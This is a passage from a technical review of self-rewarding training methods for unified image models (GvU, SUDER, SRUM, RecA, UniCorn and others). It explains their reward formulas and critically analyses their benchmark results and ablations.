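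In Han and colleagues' tests, T2I-R1 averaged 42.2 on T2I-CompBench++, slightly below the self-rewarded Janus-Pro. To keep the inputs equal, they gave T2I-R1 the bare prompts and skipped the plan. This is a reasonable way to test the drawing alone, but it removes a step T2I-R1 was trained to use. With the plan, T2I-R1's scores in Jiang and colleagues' tests average 52.8, compared with 39.2 for untrained Janus-Pro. Their score for untrained Janus-Pro is also four points higher than Han and colleagues' score, so the test set-ups differ in other ways too.

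*HermesFlow* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the comparison for Show-o, relies only partly on external scoring. It uses 5,000 captioned images to train Show-o to describe and draw at the same time. A separate language model, BERT, measures how close each description comes to the original caption. For the pictures, a tool called TIFA turns the caption into questions with expected answers, and Show-o answers them about the pictures it generated. A picture's score is the share of questions where Show-o gives the expected answer. The best and worst pictures form a pair for DPO if the best one scores above 0.6.

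In Han and colleagues' tests, HermesFlow averaged 49.65, while Show-o, the model it started from, averaged 49.66 without further training. On GenEval, HermesFlow scored two points lower than Show-o. Beating HermesFlow in these tests therefore means little more than beating Show-o. Yang and colleagues also used captions from an unrelated image collection, while Han and colleagues trained on prompts from the benchmark itself.

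A more informative experiment changed only the judge. Han and colleagues let Qwen2.5-VL-72B choose the training pictures for Janus-Pro, and SFT then raised the average to 44.8, compared with 43.3 when Janus-Pro chose its own. They conclude that self-judgment works nearly as well as a much stronger judge. But the scores could also be close because most of the gain would appear whichever of the ten pictures the model trained on. Training on randomly chosen pictures would help separate the two explanations, but their published ablations don't include such a run.

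### What did the filter do for Show-o?

This doubt is stronger for Show-o, whose judge accepts nearly everything. It rejected only one picture on the 300 texture prompts. Removing one picture in 300 can raise the average by at most about a third of a point, so the accept-or-reject verdict can't by itself explain the 6.5-point rise in the texture score after SFT.

The ranking might select better pictures if the judge is more confident about them. Comparing the true quality of the chosen pictures with the average of all ten, before any training, would test this directly.

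The judge may also have affected training by selecting prompts. Show-o's training set contains only 226 examples, although almost all of the roughly 6,000 prompts should have produced an accepted picture. The published algorithm doesn't explain why the set is so small. A prompt probably qualified only if the judge rejected at least one of its ten pictures. If Show-o rejected 1% of its pictures at random, about 10% of prompts, or nearly 600, would qualify. Rejections probably cluster on the same difficult prompts, which would bring the number closer to 226.

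The results by category fit this explanation. Show-o rejected at least one test picture in texture, shape and spatial relations, and those categories gained 6.5, 6.8 and 3.4 points. It rejected none in the other three, where scores changed by between −0.1 and 1.2 points. Across both models, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between a category's rejection rate and its improvement. They attribute this to the training data, which contained more examples from the categories with more rejections. If that is right, even a very lenient judge can help find the prompts the model needs to practice, whether or not it can find the best picture for each.

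DPO raised Show-o's score by 1.8 points and Janus-Pro's by only 0.2. This is surprising because DPO depends on putting two pictures in the right order, so Janus-Pro, which rejects about a quarter of its pictures, should have benefited more. But Show-o's learning rate was 100 times higher, so Janus-Pro may have changed too little for its preferences to make a difference. Show-o's gain may also come partly from the imitation term in the loss.

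### How likely is the prompt, given the picture?

A yes-or-no question compresses everything about a picture into one answer. Pan and colleagues' method, GvU (Generate via Understanding), uses every word of the prompt instead. The understanding branch reads the picture, and the researchers feed it the prompt as though it were a description that the model was writing. At each token, they record how probable the model considered the token that actually comes next:

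$$p_j=p_\theta(y_j\mid x,\ y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_L$ are the tokens of the prompt. The reward is their geometric mean:

$$R(x,y)=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L}p_j\Big)^{1/L}$$

The product alone is the probability of the whole prompt, which shrinks with every added token. Taking the $L$-th root puts long and short prompts on a similar scale.

Suppose the prompt is "photo of three carrots", with one token per word, and the picture shows four carrots. The model gives the words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7. Their product is 0.0504, and the reward is their geometric mean, the fourth root of that product, which is 0.47. A picture with three carrots raises the probability of "three" to 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged, so the product is 0.3024 and the reward is 0.74. An ordinary average would have risen only from 0.63 to 0.75. The geometric mean penalises a single badly fitting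 word more heavily, which is useful when a picture is right except for one detail.

The penalty weakens as the prompt gets longer. Making one word six times as probable raises the reward by 57% in a four-token prompt but by only 5% in a 40-token prompt. If nothing else differed between the pictures, GRPO would make up for the smaller gap by dividing by the spread of the scores. But small changes in the probabilities of the other 39 tokens could hide the difference.

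Pan and colleagues use the term "token-level reward" for a single number that scores the whole picture, calculated from the probability of each prompt token. GRPO receives only that number, which doesn't show which word fitted badly or which part of the picture caused the problem.

### Why common prompts have no advantage

This probability depends on the text as well as the picture. "A photo of a dog" is a likely description of many pictures, while "a photo of a white orange" is unlikely even for a perfect picture of one. If the method compared pictures across prompts, it would favour ordinary requests over strange ones.

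GRPO avoids this by comparing pictures only with others for the same prompt. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model gives the prompt without seeing any picture. The reward then splits into two factors:

$$R(x,y)=p(y)^{1/L}\times\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}\right)^{1/L}$$

The left factor measures how common the prompt is and is the same for every picture in the group. The right factor measures how much the picture raises the prompt's probability. Multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same number scales both their differences from the mean and their standard deviation by that number, so the advantages don't change. Three pictures with rewards of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 get the same advantages as three with rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

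This matters because the rewards are tiny. At the start of training, the average was 0.045, so a typical prompt token had a probability of around one in 20. The model would rarely describe a picture in the words of these prompts, one of which asks for "three carrots on the above and two microwaves on the below". The awkward phrasing lowers the reward of every picture for that prompt, so it has little effect on which picture scores highest.

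The comparison doesn't remove every distortion. The reward measures how likely the prompt is as a description of the image, which is slightly different from whether it is true. If a picture shows three carrots in a detailed kitchen, the model is more likely to mention the kitchen, so the picture may score lower than one of three carrots on a plain background, even though both satisfy the prompt. Training could then favour plain pictures. Scoring extra content lower is useful, however, when that content is a mistake, such as a fourth carrot.

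### What GvU gained

Pan and colleagues applied GvU to X-Omni, whose two branches share a language model. They trained it with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the full network. The 50,000 training prompts describe the positions, quantities and fine details of objects, which are also most of what GenEval tests.

| Test | X-Omni | X-Omni after GvU |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.68 | 0.81 |
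| GenEval, counting | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| GenEval, position | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| GenEval, colours matched to objects | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| GenEval++, overall | 0.282 | 0.404 |
| DPG-Bench (long, detailed prompts) | 84.08 | 85.68 |

The GenEval gain is probably too large to be explained entirely by errors from its old object detector, and scores also improved on GenEval++, which uses GPT-4.1 as the grader. GvU still helped when a language model rewrote the prompts to be clearer before drawing, raising the GenEval score from 0.74 to 0.84. On DPG-Bench, where X-Omni already did well, the gain was small.

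GvU's published overall score on GenEval++ is 0.404, but its category scores average 0.432. The seven categories are equal in size, so the two figures should match, as they do for all nine other models that Pan and colleagues compare. At least one of the published figures is therefore wrong. If 0.404 is right, the model drew about 34 more of the 280 pictures correctly after training. It got worse at simple counting, falling from 20 correct pictures out of 40 to 16, but improved on prompts that combined objects' positions with their colours or sizes.

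Pan and colleagues also trained a weaker version of X-Omni. It scored 0.21 on GenEval, but its understanding was about as good as the regular version's (50.69 against 49.76 on MMT-Bench, a test of image understanding). GvU raised its GenEval score by 0.29 (138%), to about 0.50, compared with a gain of 0.13 (19%) for the regular version. This fits Song and colleagues' finding in language models that a given judge helps a weak generator more than a strong one, because a weak generator's mistakes are easier to catch. The weaker version also had more room to improve, and it finished well below where the regular version started.

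Longer training doesn't explain the weak version's larger gain, since the regular version trained for more steps. The regular version's scores on all three benchmarks rose fairly steadily over its 12,000 steps. Pan and colleagues describe it as supporting more steps, which suggests that the weak version stopped improving sooner.

On GenEval++ prompts that ask for several counts at once, the weak version went from 0 to 7 correct pictures out of 40. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward transfers knowledge the generator lacked. But GRPO can reinforce only pictures the model already generates occasionally. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would get 0 out of 40 in about 45% of tests, so the weak version may already have been able to generate correct pictures, but only rarely.

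### Does the score respond to details?

To test whether the reward is sensitive to details, Pan and colleagues removed the words for number, colour or position from the prompts and scored the same pictures again. The reward fell each time, most for position words, and fell further when they removed more kinds of words. They conclude that the reward captures fine-grained agreement between text and picture.

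The test is weaker than it seems because it changes the text. Training compares different pictures for the same text, so the prompt's own probability cancels, but here it doesn't. In the carrot example, removing "three" from the prompt for the correct picture would raise the reward from 0.74 to 0.80, because "three" was the least probable of the four words. The reward falls only if the removed words were more probable than average or the remaining words become less probable without them.

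Position phrases could have this effect for purely grammatical reasons. In "on the left", the word "the" is easy to predict after "on", whatever the picture shows, so removing the phrase removes an easy word from the average. A more direct test would keep the prompt fixed and compare a picture of three carrots with an otherwise identical picture of four. The gains on GenEval suggest that the reward responds to such differences at least sometimes, but they don't show how often.

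### Scoring each direction by the other

The same idea works in reverse. If a good picture makes its prompt likely, a good description should make its picture likely. SUDER uses both directions, and Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards*. For a picture $x$ drawn from prompt $y$, and a description $d$ written for an existing image $v$, the rewards are

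$$R_{\text{draw}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad R_{\text{describe}}=\frac{1}{|v|}\log\pi_\theta(v\mid d)$$

where $|y|$ and $|v|$ are the numbers of tokens in the prompt and the image. To score a description, the model calculates how likely it would be to draw the original image from that description. No one needs to match images with captions, so the training data can be 5,600 prompts and a separate set of unlabelled images.

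The drawing reward is the logarithm of GvU's reward, apart from differences in how the two methods present the picture to the model. Taking the logarithm keeps the pictures in the same order but changes their advantages in GRPO. For example, scores of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 give advantages of −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34. The logarithms of these scores are evenly spaced, so they give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

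Hong and colleagues argue that their rewards reduce the bias towards long answers because every candidate description is scored on the same image. This removes one source of bias, but a longer description can still score higher by giving more information about the image.

Their main experiments use SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model. The model makes eight outputs for each input, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a pair:

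$$L_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|x_w|}\log\pi_\theta(x_w\mid y)-\frac{\beta}{|x_l|}\log\pi_\theta(x_l\mid y)-\gamma\right)$$

Hong and colleagues set $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, so the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes positive once the preferred picture's tokens are, on average, about 1.28 times as probable as the rejected picture's. SimPO did slightly better than GRPO. They suggest that the rewards are noisy and that using only the highest- and lowest-scoring pictures avoids some of the noise. However, nothing in the SimPO loss keeps the model close to where it started.

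SUDER raised Janus-Pro-7B's average on T2I-CompBench from 39.0 to 50.7 and its GenEval score from 0.79 to 0.84. Counting improved most on GenEval, from 0.57 to 0.70. The published T2I-CompBench results appear to combine two runs, since the colour and shape scores match a run that trained the model only to draw, and the texture score matches one that trained it both to draw and to describe images. The runs differ by about half a point at most, so this hardly affects the result. Training the model only to describe images made its drawing worse, and the colour score fell from 64.3 to 53.1.

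SUDER's two-model variant, in which each copy scores the other's outputs, outperformed the single model at both tasks. Hong and colleagues attribute this to better scoring, but having only one task to learn may also have helped each copy.

SUDER allows a better comparison with external rewards than Han and colleagues' tests do. Jiang and colleagues used rewards from outside models to train a version of T2I-R1 that generates images without a plan. This version and SUDER started from the same model, with nearly the same scores.

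| Training of Janus-Pro-7B | Source of the score | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, SFT with replay | Its own verdict | 53.2 → 73.8 | 33.5 → 39.9 | 38.6 → 56.4 |
| SUDER, drawing only | Its own prompt likelihood | 64.3 → 78.2 | 34.9 → 57.9 | 48.5 → 72.7 |
| T2I-R1 without the plan | Outside models | 63.6 → 77.5 | 35.3 → 58.5 | 49.4 → 74.5 |
| T2I-R1 with the plan | Outside models | 63.6 → 81.3 | 35.3 → 58.5 | 49.4 → 72.4 |

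SUDER and T2I-R1 without the plan score within two points of each other in all three categories, so for matching attributes to objects, the model's own likelihoods seem to work about as well as a set of specialised outside models. T2I-R1 with the plan is still clearly better on spatial relations, scoring 33.8 to SUDER's 25.2, perhaps because T2I-R1's reward includes an object detector that checks positions.

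Prompt likelihood also raised the shape score much more than Han and colleagues' verdicts did, from a similar starting point. The scoring method may not be the reason, because SUDER keeps generating new images as the model changes, while Han and colleagues train mostly on images from the original model.

All these benchmarks measure whether a picture matches its prompt, and a model can score higher on them while its pictures get uglier. When Jiang and colleagues used only the question-answering model's yes-or-no probabilities as the reward, the colour score reached 81.7, slightly above the full T2I-R1's. But human raters gave the pictures 0.218 for visual quality, compared with 2.063 for the version trained on all three outside models. T2I-R1 without the plan also produced less varied pictures than untrained Janus-Pro. A self-reward based on a yes-or-no answer or on prompt likelihood has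 no separate term for appearance or variety, so both could decline in the same way without lowering the benchmark score.

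## Can the judge say which part of an image is wrong?

A single score for a whole picture doesn't identify which part is wrong. SRUM (Self-Rewarding for Unified Multimodal Models; Jin et al., October 2025) scores each region separately and uses the scores to set how strongly the generator is trained to imitate each region.

### Marking the regions

Bagel first draws pictures for the prompts in T2I-CompBench's training set, using its "think" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it draws. An external segmentation model, Segment Anything, then proposes boxes around the objects, and Bagel's understanding branch discards the boxes that don't fit the prompt. BLIP3-o, the other model in the experiments, can propose its own boxes.

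For each remaining box, the understanding branch identifies the main object and gives it a single score from −1 to 1 for both relevance to the prompt and visual quality. Scores from −0.4 to 0.4 mean the object is neutral or acceptable, and scores of −0.5 or below are for objects that are badly deformed or irrelevant and distracting. The branch is also instructed to give a written reason, which Jin and colleagues expect to make the scores more reliable.

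Under a second set of instructions, the judge gives one score for the layout of the whole picture. For example, a picture with a cat on the wrong side of a dog gets −0.7, and a picture whose prompt doesn't specify a layout gets a neutral score. Jin and colleagues rescale this score to run from 0 to 1, because otherwise a negative layout score multiplied by a negative region score would give a positive number. The judge stays frozen, and it scores every picture once, before training starts.

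The published example is a picture for the prompt "a microwave hidden by a horse". The global score is 1.00, and the reason given is that the horse stands in front of the microwave. Every box labelled as a horse scores 0.95, the microwave scores 0.50, and the floor scores 0, with no reasons given for these scores.

The boxes overlap a lot. One of the horse boxes contains the microwave's whole box, so the same part of the picture scores 0.95 as a horse and 0.50 as a microwave. Jin and colleagues don't explain how they combine the two scores. The microwave's box covers about a fifth of the picture, so the microwave may be easier to see than a perfect score for "hidden" would imply.

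### From scores to weights

Bagel draws by a variant of diffusion called flow matching. Instead of the noise alone, it learns to predict the "velocity", which is the noise $\epsilon$ minus the clean picture $x_0$. Here $x_0$ is the picture that Bagel drew earlier, in compressed form. The prediction error is

$$e=v_\theta-(\epsilon-x_0)$$

and plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would minimise its square everywhere in the picture. SRUM multiplies the squared error at each location by the global score $\alpha$ and the regional score $R$, then adds a reference term:

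$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha R\odot e^2\big]+\lambda_c\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^2\big]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication location by location. Jin and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda_c$ and got the best results with 0.5. Because both terms contain the same error, they combine into one:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha R+0.5)\odot e^2\big]$$

The net weight on a region is therefore the product of the two scores plus 0.5. The first three rows below use the scores from the horse picture, and the last two are invented.

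| Region | Global score | Regional score | Product | Net weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.45 | Imitated strongly |
| Microwave | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Imitated |
| Floor | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Imitated at half weight |
| Blurred hoof | 1.00 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.20 | Imitated weakly |
| Extra head | 1.00 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.40 | Pushed away |

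Jin and colleagues' project page calls every negative product "repulsion", but this is true only of the first term. With the reference term included, a product of −0.3 still leaves a weight of 0.2, so the model keeps learning to draw the blurred hoof, though about seven times more weakly than it learns to draw the horse. The weight is negative only when the product is below −0.5. Training then increases the error in that region, which pushes the model away from what it drew there.

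A negative weight doesn't show the model what to draw instead. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) at least pairs each rejected picture with a preferred one. The loss in a negatively weighted region also has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the prediction gets worse. In SRUM, the only limits on how far training pushes the prediction away are the positively weighted regions, which train the same parameters, and the length of training.

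The reference term also differs from the reference model in DPO. It simply trains the model to imitate its own pictures, including their flaws. The project page calls the term a KL constraint, but the formula contains no copy of the original model.

Multiplying the scores makes regional criticism count less as a picture's layout gets worse. Assuming the rescaling is linear, a global score of −0.7 becomes 0.15. If a region in that picture scores −0.8, the product is −0.12 and the net weight is 0.38. The same region in a picture with a perfect layout would have a weight of −0.3. A picture with the worst possible layout gets a weight of 0.5 everywhere, so the model is still trained to imitate it.

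SRUM is also more vulnerable to a lenient judge than group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the average score for each prompt. If the judge gave 0.95 to every region and layout, all the weights would be about equal and SRUM would amount to supervised fine-tuning on unfiltered pictures.

### What SRUM gained

The headline result is a rise from 82.18 to 88.37 on T2I-CompBench, with Qwen2.5-VL as the grader. This compares untrained Bagel drawing directly with trained Bagel reasoning first. Comparing like with like gives smaller gains:

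| Model | Before | After SRUM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel, drawing directly | 82.18 | 86.55 | 4.37 |
| Bagel, reasoning first | 84.46 | 88.37 | 3.91 |
| BLIP3-o | 84.66 | 85.75 | 1.09 |

Bagel's gain with reasoning is better evidence for the method than its gain without reasoning. All of its training pictures came from its reasoning mode, and reasoning alone raises the untrained model's score by 2.28 points, so some of the gain without reasoning may come from imitating those pictures. The training prompts also come from the same benchmark as the test prompts, as in Han and colleagues' experiments. The gains are smaller on the benchmark's traditional automatic metrics.

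Jin and colleagues trained a control model on the same pictures without rewards, to separate the effect of the scores from that of the pictures. They compared the models on T2I-ReasonBench, whose prompts require some inference, such as working out what an idiom means. All three models generated images directly.

| Category | Bagel | Same pictures, no rewards | SRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms | 34.46 | 39.43 | 40.51 |
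| Entities | 49.70 | 50.53 | 52.85 |
| Science | 47.52 | 47.45 | 47.83 |
| Text | 43.59 | 44.08 | 45.83 |
| Overall | 43.82 | 45.37 | 46.75 |

The control produced 1.55 of the 2.93 points, so slightly more than half of the improvement came without a judge. For idioms, the control produced about five points out of six. The scores mattered more for entities and text.

On GenEval, the judge's scores seem to have prevented training from making the model worse. Averaged over the six categories, Bagel scored 84.7% before training, 83.0% after training without rewards (the control), and 85.3% after training with SRUM. The control lost five points on position and four on matching colours to objects, while SRUM lost nothing on either. SRUM's overall gain of 0.6 points is too small to mean much by itself, but its 2.3-point advantage over the control suggests that the judge's scores contain useful information.

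The method takes little compute. Scoring 6,000 pictures takes less than four hours on one H100 GPU, and training takes 12.5 GPU-hours, compared with 12.4 for the control. Jin and colleagues also report failures that better scoring of regions would not fix. In one example, they asked for the fruit matching the answer to a short sum. The model should have drawn a watermelon, but it drew an apple because its language side got the sum wrong.

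### How much did the regional scores contribute?

Removing the regional scores lowered Bagel's T2I-CompBench result by 1.04 points when it generated images directly and by 0.76 points when it reasoned first, about a quarter and a fifth of the respective total gains. Knowing which part of an image is wrong therefore helps, but most of the improvement remains without it.

Removing the global score or the reference term also made the results worse. So did replacing the graded scores with zeros and ones, although it isn't clear why. If each score is either 0 or 1, the net weight can't fall below 0.5, so this change removes the repulsion as well as the gradations. Testing graded scores from 0 to 1 would show which of them matters.

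Jin and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-VL-72B grade Bagel's unfinished pictures at each step of generation. The global score mostly improved the layout, in the early steps, while the regional scores improved the details, in the later steps. This fits how diffusion models work, since they settle the rough arrangement of a picture before the fine detail. It also makes the regional scores more credible, because they improved the details, as intended.

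### Is the model its own best judge?

Jin and colleagues replaced Bagel's understanding branch, which they list at 7 billion parameters, with external judges from the Qwen2.5-VL family. Untrained Bagel with reasoning scores 84.46 on T2I-CompBench, the benchmark used for all the results below.

| Judge | Regional scores only | Regional and global scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 85.78 | 87.52 |
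| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 85.53 | 88.01 |
| Bagel's own understanding branch | – | 88.37 |

The internal judge did as well as a much larger external one. Its lead of 0.36 points is too small to conclude that it did better, especially without repeated runs. If individual picture scores have a standard deviation of about 25 points, an average over 2,400 pictures has a standard error of about half a point.

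Adding the global score seems to matter more than using a larger judge. In the table, adding the score improved the results by 1.74 points with the smaller Qwen judge and 2.48 with the larger one. Making the judge more than four times as large changed the results by half a point or less.

Jin and colleagues attribute the internal judge's success to its agreement with the final evaluator. On a saved set of pictures and prompts, its scores correlated with the evaluator's at 0.58, compared with 0.43 for an external judge. On a measure of how well each judge separated the pictures to accept from those to reject, the internal judge scored 0.67 and the external one scored −0.31.

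The final evaluator is a Qwen2.5-VL model, so a judge from the same family should be more likely to agree with it. Its agreement was instead lower, which suggests that the judges differed in how they used the scoring instructions, not in how well they could see the pictures. A negative separation would normally mean that an external judge preferred the pictures it should have rejected. That is hard to reconcile with a positive correlation, and even harder with the gains of more than three points from training on either Qwen judge's scores.

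Differences in how judges use the scale could explain the result even if the judges are equally skilled. SRUM puts the scores directly into the loss, and Jin and colleagues chose the reference weight of 0.5 in experiments with Bagel's own scores. Suppose two judges agree on which regions are good, but one scores good and bad regions 0.9 and −0.6 while the other scores them 0.8 and 0.2. With a perfect layout, the first judge's weights are 1.4 and −0.1, and the second's are 1.3 and 0.7, so the second judge barely discourages the bad regions. Rescaling each judge's scores to the same average and spread before training would make the comparison fairer.

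The control without rewards suggests that much of the gain may also be available with almost any judge. Shuffling the scores among the pictures would test this, but Jin and colleagues don't report such a run. Han and colleagues' experiment with Janus-Pro also lacked this test, and the larger external judge did slightly better there. Together, the two experiments suggest that a model can replace an external judge with little loss on this kind of prompt, but they don't show that the gain depends on the model using its own judgment.

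### Using understanding without a judge

The understanding branch can also guide the generator without scoring anything. Xie, Darrell and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* that captions leave out most of what is in a picture. For instance, captions rarely mention that broccoli is green, so a model learns to draw green broccoli even when the prompt asks for yellow.

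Their method, RecA, uses the picture itself as a very detailed prompt. The understanding encoder turns a picture $x$ into a set of features $h(x)$, the same features that the model uses to answer questions about it. The generator receives them with a short instruction $t$, such as "Describe the image in detail", and learns to redraw the picture:

$$L_{\text{RecA}}=\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(t,h(x)),\,x\big)$$

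Here $f_\theta$ is the generator's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's usual image-generation loss. The training images need no captions and don't have to come from the model. After training, the model takes ordinary text prompts again.

RecA provides a target for every part of the picture, which SRUM's negative weights can't do. But it trains on whatever pictures the researchers supply, so it doesn't search for the generator's mistakes. It also depends on what the encoder recognises. In one test, a model given the features of a pink banana drew a pink shoe.

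The method works only if the features capture an image's meaning without too much of its detail. Bagel's GenEval score rose from 78.8 to 82.4 when the encoder read images at 224 by 224 pixels, but only to 79.2 at 512 by 512. The score fell slightly when Xie and colleagues used features from Bagel's generation encoder instead. In a version of Show-o that reads images through an image tokeniser, the training loss fell almost to zero because the model was copying the input tokens, and the images it generated got worse.

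The strongest evidence for RecA is a comparison on Harmon, a unified model with 1.5 billion parameters that scored 72.9 on GenEval before training. SFT on a set of captioned Midjourney pictures raised this to 74.8, and RecA on pictures from the same set, without the captions, raised it to 85.7. Training Bagel with RecA took 27 GPU-hours. RecA failed on BLIP3-o, which could already reconstruct pictures and got worse at it after training.

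It's unclear whether SRUM or RecA is better. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Bagel scored 86.45 on T2I-CompBench with RecA and 88.37 with SRUM, but SRUM had trained on prompts from that benchmark and RecA had not. Xie and colleagues ran the benchmark with a Qwen grader, as Jin and colleagues had, and found that RecA raised Bagel's score from 86.74 to 87.89. Their score for untrained Bagel is 4.56 points above Jin and colleagues' score for the same model drawing directly, so the difference in set-up is larger than SRUM's whole gain.

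The counting results are a reason for caution about both methods. SRUM raised Bagel's counting score by 8.1 points on T2I-CompBench but by only 2 on GenEval. RecA raised Harmon's by 10.6 points on T2I-CompBench and 2.7 on GenEval, and Xie and colleagues list counting among RecA's weaknesses. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so the larger gains may be real. But Qwen may also be scoring clearer pictures higher even when they contain the wrong number of objects.

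## Can the model also write its own tasks?

The prompts in most of the image loops so far came from outside the model, often from a benchmark's training set. These prompts determine which mistakes a loop can find, since a model that is never asked to draw a mirror reflection never trains on the reflections it gets wrong. Some newer systems also have the model write the tasks. Such tasks take little effort to produce and are unlimited in number, but they can drift towards what the model already does well, and errors shared by the understanding and generation branches become harder to notice.

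### From templates to self-written prompts

*UniRL* (Mao, Yang and Shou, 2025), an early system, used a program to write the tasks. The program filled GenEval-style templates with the names of 160 everyday objects, 80 of them suggested by GPT-4o. Each prompt has a matching question and answer. For "a photo of three vases", the question is how many items the image shows, and the answer is "three vases". All the images come from the model, which draws each picture and then answers the question about it. Its reward depends on how many of the expected keywords its answer contains.

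Show-o's GenEval score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and to 0.71 with a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Janus, the predecessor of Janus-Pro, went from 0.60 to 0.65 with GRPO. The training prompts didn't overlap with GenEval's, but they followed the same six categories, which probably helped. On DSG-1K, which has different prompts, no model gained more than 0.05.

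In *UniCorn*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) have the model write the prompts too. Given different instructions, Bagel acts as proposer, solver and judge. The proposer writes 5,000 prompts in ten categories, such as portraits, counting and spatial reasoning. The solver draws eight pictures for each prompt, and the judge writes an assessment of each picture followed by a score from 0 to 10. If the best picture scores below 7, the researchers drop all eight.

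Most self-reward methods discard the judge's text once they have the score. Fang and colleagues use it to make training examples, alongside the selected pictures:

| Kind of example | What the model receives | What it learns to produce | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Prompt | The best picture | 5,000 |
| Caption | The best picture | The prompt | 5,000 |
| Judgement | Prompt and a picture | The written assessment and mark | 3,000 |
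| Reflection | Prompt, a worse picture and its assessment | The best picture | 1,000 |

The full training raised Bagel's score on short prompts from TIIF, a test of following instructions, from 71.0 to 74.7. Training on generation examples alone raised it only to 72.3, and lowered the model's score on the perception part of MME, a test of image understanding, from 1,685 to 311. After the full training, the MME score was 1,660. Training on only the other three kinds of examples raised the TIIF score to 73.4, so they helped more than the generation examples did, although the reflection examples also train the model to draw.

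Bagel's scores also rose from 78 to 82 on GenEval, from 84.0 to 86.8 on DPG-Bench, and from 50 to 55 on WISE, whose prompts require world knowledge. On T2I-CompBench, its score rose from 82.2 to 88.5. SRUM, which trained Bagel on that benchmark's own prompts, raised the same starting score to 86.55 when Bagel drew directly. The methods differ in other ways, but using self-written prompts doesn't seem to have hurt the results. On OneIG, a broader benchmark, the score rose from 36.1 to 42.6. About two-thirds of that gain came from rendering text in pictures, and the score for variety fell from 25.1 to 20.3.

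### Questions about real images

*Ask, Solve, Generate* (Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2026) starts from 10,000 unlabelled images instead of a list of topics. It freezes the original model and trains three small LoRA adapters: a proposer that writes questions about the images, a solver that answers them, and a generator that draws. Three of every five training steps are for understanding and two are for drawing.

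In an understanding step, the proposer writes three questions about an image, and the solver answers each one under seven differently worded instructions. If $p_c$ is the share of answers that are $c$, the entropy measures how much the answers disagree:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

Seven identical answers give an entropy of 0, while five answers of "three" and two of "four" give 0.60. The proposer's reward favours medium disagreement, because a question that always gets the same answer may be too easy and one that gets seven different answers may be unanswerable.

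The solver can also give the same answer seven times while being unsure of it. Thawkar and colleagues therefore add solver token entropy, which is the highest entropy among the model's next-token probabilities over the first five tokens of an answer. Ranking this value against 128 recent ones gives a difficulty $d$ between 0 and 1. The proposer's reward is a weighted sum:

$$R_{\text{propose}}=w_1d+w_2r$$

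where $r$ runs from −1 to 1 and is highest for medium disagreement. The solver's reward is for agreeing with its own most common answer, with penalties for vague or long ones. Nothing checks whether the most common answer is true.

In a drawing step, the solver writes a caption $y$ for a real image, and the generator draws three pictures from it. The solver then answers the same $M$ questions about the real image and about each drawn picture $x$:

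$$S_{\text{questions}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}m(\hat a_j,a_j)$$

Here $a_j$ is the answer for the real image and $\hat a_j$ is the one for the drawn image. The function $m$ gives a weight of 0.7 to how well the answers match and 0.3 to how consistently the solver repeats its answer. A drawn image can therefore earn 0.3 on a question if the solver gives the same answer every time, even when that answer doesn't match the one for the real image.

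The solver also captions the drawn picture. This new caption $\hat y$ gives a cycle-consistency score, which is high if the text survives being turned into a picture and back:

$$S_{\text{cycle}}=\tfrac12\,\text{sim}(y,\hat y)+\tfrac12\,\text{sim}(x,y)$$

The similarity measures stay frozen, and for some models they come from an outside network like CLIP. The full reward is

$$R_{\text{draw}}=0.65\,S_{\text{questions}}+0.20\,S_{\text{cycle}}+0.10\,S_{\text{variety}}-0.20\,S_{\text{contradiction}}$$

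The variety term rewards a picture for differing from the other two, and the last term penalises a yes-or-no answer that differs from the expected one. A low-quality set of prompt and questions reduces the whole reward.

The researchers used this recipe on BLIP3-o, Bagel and VARGPT-v1.1, which draw by diffusion, flow matching and predicting image tokens respectively. GenEval rose by three points on each, from 84 to 87, 82 to 85, and 53 to 56. Scores on MMMU, a set of exam questions about images, rose by 2.2, 3.5 and 3.0 points. They then removed parts of the method on BLIP3-o:

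| Version of BLIP3-o | MMMU | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.6 | 84 |
| Full method | 52.8 | 87 |
| Without solver token entropy | 51.0 | 86 |
| Without answer agreement | 51.5 | 86 |
| Without questions about drawn pictures | 52.5 | 84 |
| Without re-captioning | 52.3 | 85 |
| Understanding steps only | 52.5 | 83 |
| Drawing steps only | 50.6 | 86 |
| Training on the model's own pictures only | 52.0 | 85 |

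Without the questions, the cycle score produced no gain on GenEval. Drawing steps alone produced two of the three points, so most of the gain didn't depend on the solver improving. Thawkar and colleagues argue that a better solver gives the generator better rewards, and the third point is consistent with that. But the runs used one random seed by default, so a one-point difference is weak evidence.

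### When both branches make the same mistake

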